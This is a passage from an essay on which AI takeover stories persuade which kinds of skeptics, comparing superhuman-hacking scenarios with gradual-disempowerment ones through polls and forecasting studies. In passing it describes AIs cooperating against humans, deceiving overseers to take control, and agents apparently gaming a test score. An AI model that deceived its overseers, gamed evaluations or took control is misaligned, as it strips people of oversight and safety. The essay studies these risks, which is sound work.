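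A response in the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* first argues, as Yudkowsky and Soares might, that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any we can think of. It then points out that AIs would be producing the defenses Buterin relies on, and that in this scenario the best AIs are all on the same side, so they could fail to produce whichever defense mattered most. The second argument is stronger for a skeptic because it doesn't depend on unknown methods. But the story it defends is still about superhuman AI, and it assumes instead that people have delegated their defense to AIs and that the AIs cooperate against them.

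The worry about useless defenses is also much more serious for some weaker stories than for others. A story about a mediocre hacker can lead readers to propose better network security. When people in a story hand over control, nobody has to break in, so readers are more likely to ask who can still reverse a decision and what would make a company stop. If a law halved the first reader's estimate of the chance that people carry on after warnings, that reader's estimate for the replacement route would fall from 10 percent to 5. The same law would also help against a superhuman hacker if it took effect before anyone built one.

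## How skeptical readers respond

Readers who call a takeover story far-fetched may doubt different parts of it. Some may doubt that AI will ever have the abilities the story gives it. Others may grant those abilities but expect companies, voters and governments to step in long before the end. Some accept most of the events but don't believe that they would destroy humanity or make it lose control for good. Taking superhuman hacking out of a story addresses the doubt about ability, but it leaves the doubts about institutions and severity in place and can even strengthen them.

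### Ability, institutions and severity

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne base the case for existential risk on two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then classify the ways humanity could survive. A reader who doubts AI's abilities denies the first premise. Doubts about institutions and doubts about severity both concern what would happen after AI became that powerful, but they call for different answers.

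The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a version of all three doubts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has over the world, and expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is weak evidence against that prediction, because giving up 21 pence is a very small sacrifice.

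Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company would try out a system on less important work before trusting it with anything critical, so a system that badly misread its orders would fail early. They take job losses, inequality and concentrated power seriously, but think ordinary policy can deal with them. A story without superhuman hacking therefore answers only part of their case. Christiano's factory story does address their point about early testing, because its machines pass every test that people can still understand.

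A computational physicist who has written a series of essays against AI doom first questions whether an AI would be able to take over. Every complex program has bugs and every person has mental flaws, so the physicist expects AI to have flaws too. He or she expects developers to remove the ones that affect an AI's job, but not the ones that would only hinder it in conquering the planet. Some steps in a takeover, such as designing new proteins, would also require long trial and error, which would give people time to notice.

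Karnofsky's story avoids much of this objection because its AIs need only ordinary skills and large numbers. But the physicist also expects AIs with different goals to compete, and some to attack too early as a result, like Sotala's desperate AIs. If one killed ten million people before it failed, governments would respond with regulation, monitoring and safety research, making the next attempt harder. Humanity wins if the difficulty rises faster than AI improves. This second objection is stronger against stories with less capable AIs, because a weaker AI is more likely to fail publicly.

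In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares an AI takeover to a civil war or revolution, where people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. That is a reasonable answer if the AIs wait for one another, but it doesn't work for the physicist's desperate AIs, which can't wait.

Karnofsky defines "defeat" as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. He can believe in a war against human-level AIs, but he doubts that the softer harms in stories like Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" would bring down civilization. So removing the hostile AI from a story to win over one skeptic may lose a reader who was already worried.

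| Story | Doubt about ability | Doubt about institutions | Doubt about severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | Remains | Partly answered, since the AI hides from fairly competent people | Answered, since humanity dies |
| Karnofsky's copies | Mostly answered by numbers | Partly answered, since running the copies is profitable | Answered, since the AIs defeat everyone |
| Christiano's Part II | Partly answered, though the AIs must still deceive their overseers | Remains | Answered if people can't rebuild |
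| Critch's production web | Mostly answered | Remains | Answered, since humans go extinct |
| Christiano's Part I and *Gradual Disempowerment* | Mostly answered in the milder versions | Remains | Partly answered, since many people might live comfortably |
| Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" | Mostly answered | Remains | Remains unless the collapse is permanent |

Disaster stories that do not need superhuman hacking or persuasion should appeal most to readers whose only serious doubt is whether AI could have those abilities. Readers who also trust institutions to prevent a disaster would need evidence about those institutions, which a story can't provide.

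### Trying arguments on the public

No known experiment has given readers a failure story with superhuman hacking or persuasion and a matching story without them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes the nearest thing, an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

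Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. An eleventh was a control, arguing only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. The table shows the results for seven of the ten.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Raised them most | Human non-alignment | People given much more power may choose futures that others find catastrophic |
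| Raised them most | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them |
| Raised them most | Speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Raised them less | Second species | AI dominates humans as humans dominate other animals |
| Raised them less | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly competent AIs gain power and pursue goals that are bad for people |
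| Raised them less | Inferiority | AIs make better decisions than people, so people let them make most decisions |
| Among the worst | Multi-agent dynamics | Competition leads to outcomes that nobody wants |

The three most effective arguments don't require an AI that is hostile to humanity, but this supports stories without a superhuman enemy less than it first appears to. The argument about human non-alignment concerns what powerful people would do, not losing control to AI. Inferiority, the argument closest to Christiano's and Kulveit's stories, ranked in the middle, and the argument closest to Critch's did badly.

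The ranking of the arguments is also unreliable. If the main round divided its 500 people evenly, about 45 read each argument. Overall, 20 percent of people raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, which works out to roughly nine people raising and seven lowering per argument. A few different answers could have changed the ranking. The argument about music was the third worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful error checking.

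In an earlier round, when each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments, and estimates in the main round rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Skeptics usually think of counterarguments themselves, so the earlier round may better indicate how they would react.

Stories that include superhuman AI can also change minds. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent,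 severe disempowerment if companies could develop AI largely unimpeded rose from about 50 to 70 percent.

The newcomers' estimates moved most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but two people are far too few to establish that experts react differently. The survey also had no control group, and the speaker whose arguments it tested co-wrote it. Above all, people who choose to attend such a talk and start at 50 percent are hardly skeptics. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5 percent.

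Setting a story close to the reader's own life may help more than changing what the AI can do. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write about their own lives under some policy failure while an AI suggested the next few words. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and its scenario was a 14-month wait to see a specialist because of cuts to training grants. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

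| Subject | Felt closer than after the expert's story | More support for policy than after the expert's story | More support than after unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but clearly changed policy views only on satellites. Neither experiment concerned AI takeover or measured how likely people thought the disaster was. Still, the results suggest that stories in which disaster unfolds slowly may have an advantage, because their events are more familiar. Readers can easily imagine a manager who approves every AI recommendation, and some may have worked for one, but few have any experience of stopping an AI from escaping a server. Even so, readers who feel the danger is close may still oppose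 action to prevent it.

### Researchers and forecasters

People who build AI seem to prefer technical writing to philosophical arguments about catastrophe. Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate readings and talks on AI safety by how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. Gates and Burns picked the researchers at random from those who had published at leading conferences in 2021. The clear favorite was *More is Different for AI*, a series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just behind an essay by Cotra. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and disliked speculation and an emphasis on fear.

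But the study shows only what researchers will read willingly, not whether a milder failure story would change their minds. In the discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates's account of the study, one commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts never explicitly claim that AI could be an existential risk, and guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Another suspected that the ratings partly reflected the authors' status, and proposed swapping the names on the texts to find out. Gates agreed that status probably mattered.

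The security researcher Nicholas Carlini is a skeptic who changed his mind. In 2019 he attended a dinner at OpenAI to argue that the company was being unreasonably cautious about its GPT-2 model. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) says he was right only because GPT-2 was too incompetent to do any harm. He reports that many reasonable researchers think AI doom sounds like science fiction, and then also dismiss much closer dangers.

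Carlini's examples start with harms that require only ordinary ability. A convincing personal scam can take a human attacker hours or days of research, so attackers reserve such scams for valuable targets. An AI that did the same work cheaply could try it on everyone. Carlini also covers surveillance, job losses and the power that employers would gain from AI workers who never object to an order. He asks people who fear doom to talk to the public about risks it is "willing to hear about", since he places doom further along the same scale. His approach answers doubts about AI's ability well, but a reader can accept that AI could cause the scams and layoffs he describes without accepting that it could cause extinction.

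*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough attempt to reconcile skeptics with worried experts. The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants debate for eight weeks in 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

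The skeptics and the concerned group barely converged. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three had become more hopeful about institutions but had not necessarily changed their minds about AI.

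All three doubts appear in this disagreement, although both groups gave a roughly 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of thinking. Their disagreement about ability was over how long AI would then take to leave humans far behind. They also disagreed about how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

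The forecasts also depended on the definition of catastrophe. The headline forecasts covered extinction and a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people, or less than $1 trillion of yearly output, for at least a million years. A rich but powerless humanity, as in Part I of *What failure looks like*, would not have counted. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included halved populations and very low well-being, the medians were 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Slow stories may fit the skeptics' expectations better than Sable does, if the stories can take centuries and end in something short of extinction.

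The skeptics distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, so a slow story that replaces one superhuman ability with four assumptions about society would give them more steps to distrust. They said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. In one illustration of how informative a question could be, a skeptic who starts at 1 percent would rise to 3.37 percent if the event happened and fall to 0.41 percent if it didn't. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration than any story is, although the agents apparently aimed more at a good test score than at escaping human control.

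Specialists in AI safety have also moved away from the classic takeover story, without agreeing on a replacement. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers contacted said which kinds of catastrophe would be most likely if AI caused one. Sixty-nine percent had, since entering the field, lowered their estimate of the chance that a single AI quickly takes over the world. They may have done so only because they came to think that another disaster would happen first.

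The median estimate for each of the five scenarios in the survey was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and "other scenarios" got 20 percent. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents weren't sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They answered in August 2020, before ChatGPT, so the results may no longer represent the field. But they show that researchers who work on AI risk had many different stories in mind.

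### When extra detail makes a story sound likelier

Adding a detail to a story can make it less probable but more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer.

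Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general, the probability that A and B are both true can't exceed the probability that A is true. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging otherwise the conjunction fallacy. People make it because the longer description fits Linda better, and they judge by the fit.

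Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 percent, and the second group's was 0.47 percent. Adding the invasion made the forecast more specific, and so less likely, but it also gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension.

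Adding hacking to an AI disaster story can make it more believable while making it less probable. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI systems take control by some route, and a fifth of that chance comes from routes that begin with an AI breaking into the world's banks. The story with the break-in then has a 1 percent chance. A reader may still find it more believable than the claim that AI takes control somehow, because it includes a specific route. If an author leaves the route open, the claim becomes five times as probable, but a skeptic may complain that it is vague.

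Most of the slow stories, however, replace hacking with assumptions about firms, voters and repairs instead of just removing it. Neither version includes all of the other's claims, so the conjunction rule can't be used to tell which is more likely. The reader has to estimate how likely the assumptions are, as in the earlier example with invented probabilities. The slow story may also be harder to picture, because its causes are spread across thousands of companies, so it could have less effect on readers even if it is the better argument.

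The wording of a survey question can change the result. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had suffered one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second group, which is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent made that mistake. An experiment on failure stories could ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI takes control, and in how many it does so by hacking.

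Authors may therefore have to choose between the most persuasive version of their case and the most probable one. In the discussion of Gates's study, one commenter suggested introducing AI risk through uncontroversial points and letting researchers work out the implications. Another was alarmed at the idea of selecting arguments for how convincing they are instead of whether they are true. The first commenter replied that nobody should say anything untrue, and that people can still reject an argument after thinking about it. This is a fair defense of starting with a mild story, but it would not excuse adding a break-in that the author considers unlikely just because readers will remember it.

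### One vivid story among many

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai warned that a vivid story about one AI risk can stick in readers' minds and lead them to think that risk is the main or only one. He wanted authors to stress heavily that it is one of many. Leaving out superhuman hacking doesn't solve this problem. A reader who remembers only the production web may support rules for automated companies and forget about stolen models, and a reader who remembers only Sable may do the reverse. Readers can also remember a story the author never told, as the Vox article about Christiano's essay showed.

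Dai listed several futures that Christiano's essay left out or barely mentioned. In one, groups of people settle space with the help of their AIs, and each group builds its own idea of utopia, but some of these turn out to be terrible. In another, AI-run companies keep merging because AIs can coordinate more easily than people can. Some countries forbid these mergers, but others allow them to gain an advantage. Eventually a single AI runs a whole economy, and it later turns on humanity.

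Christiano replied that merging AIs could make the dangers he described worse without changing the broad outline. He described failure in a world where business continues more or less as usual because he wanted readers to separate objections to the existence of any risk from objections to things that would aggravate it, such as very sudden progress, war or inattention.

A disaster story without superhuman hacking or persuasion is useful even when it fails to convince a skeptic. If a skeptic says that no AI could hack its way out of a laboratory, an author can offer a story in which nobody needs to hack anything. A skeptic who still isn't convinced must have another objection, perhaps that voters would revolt or that people would live well enough without being in charge, and the two can then argue about that.
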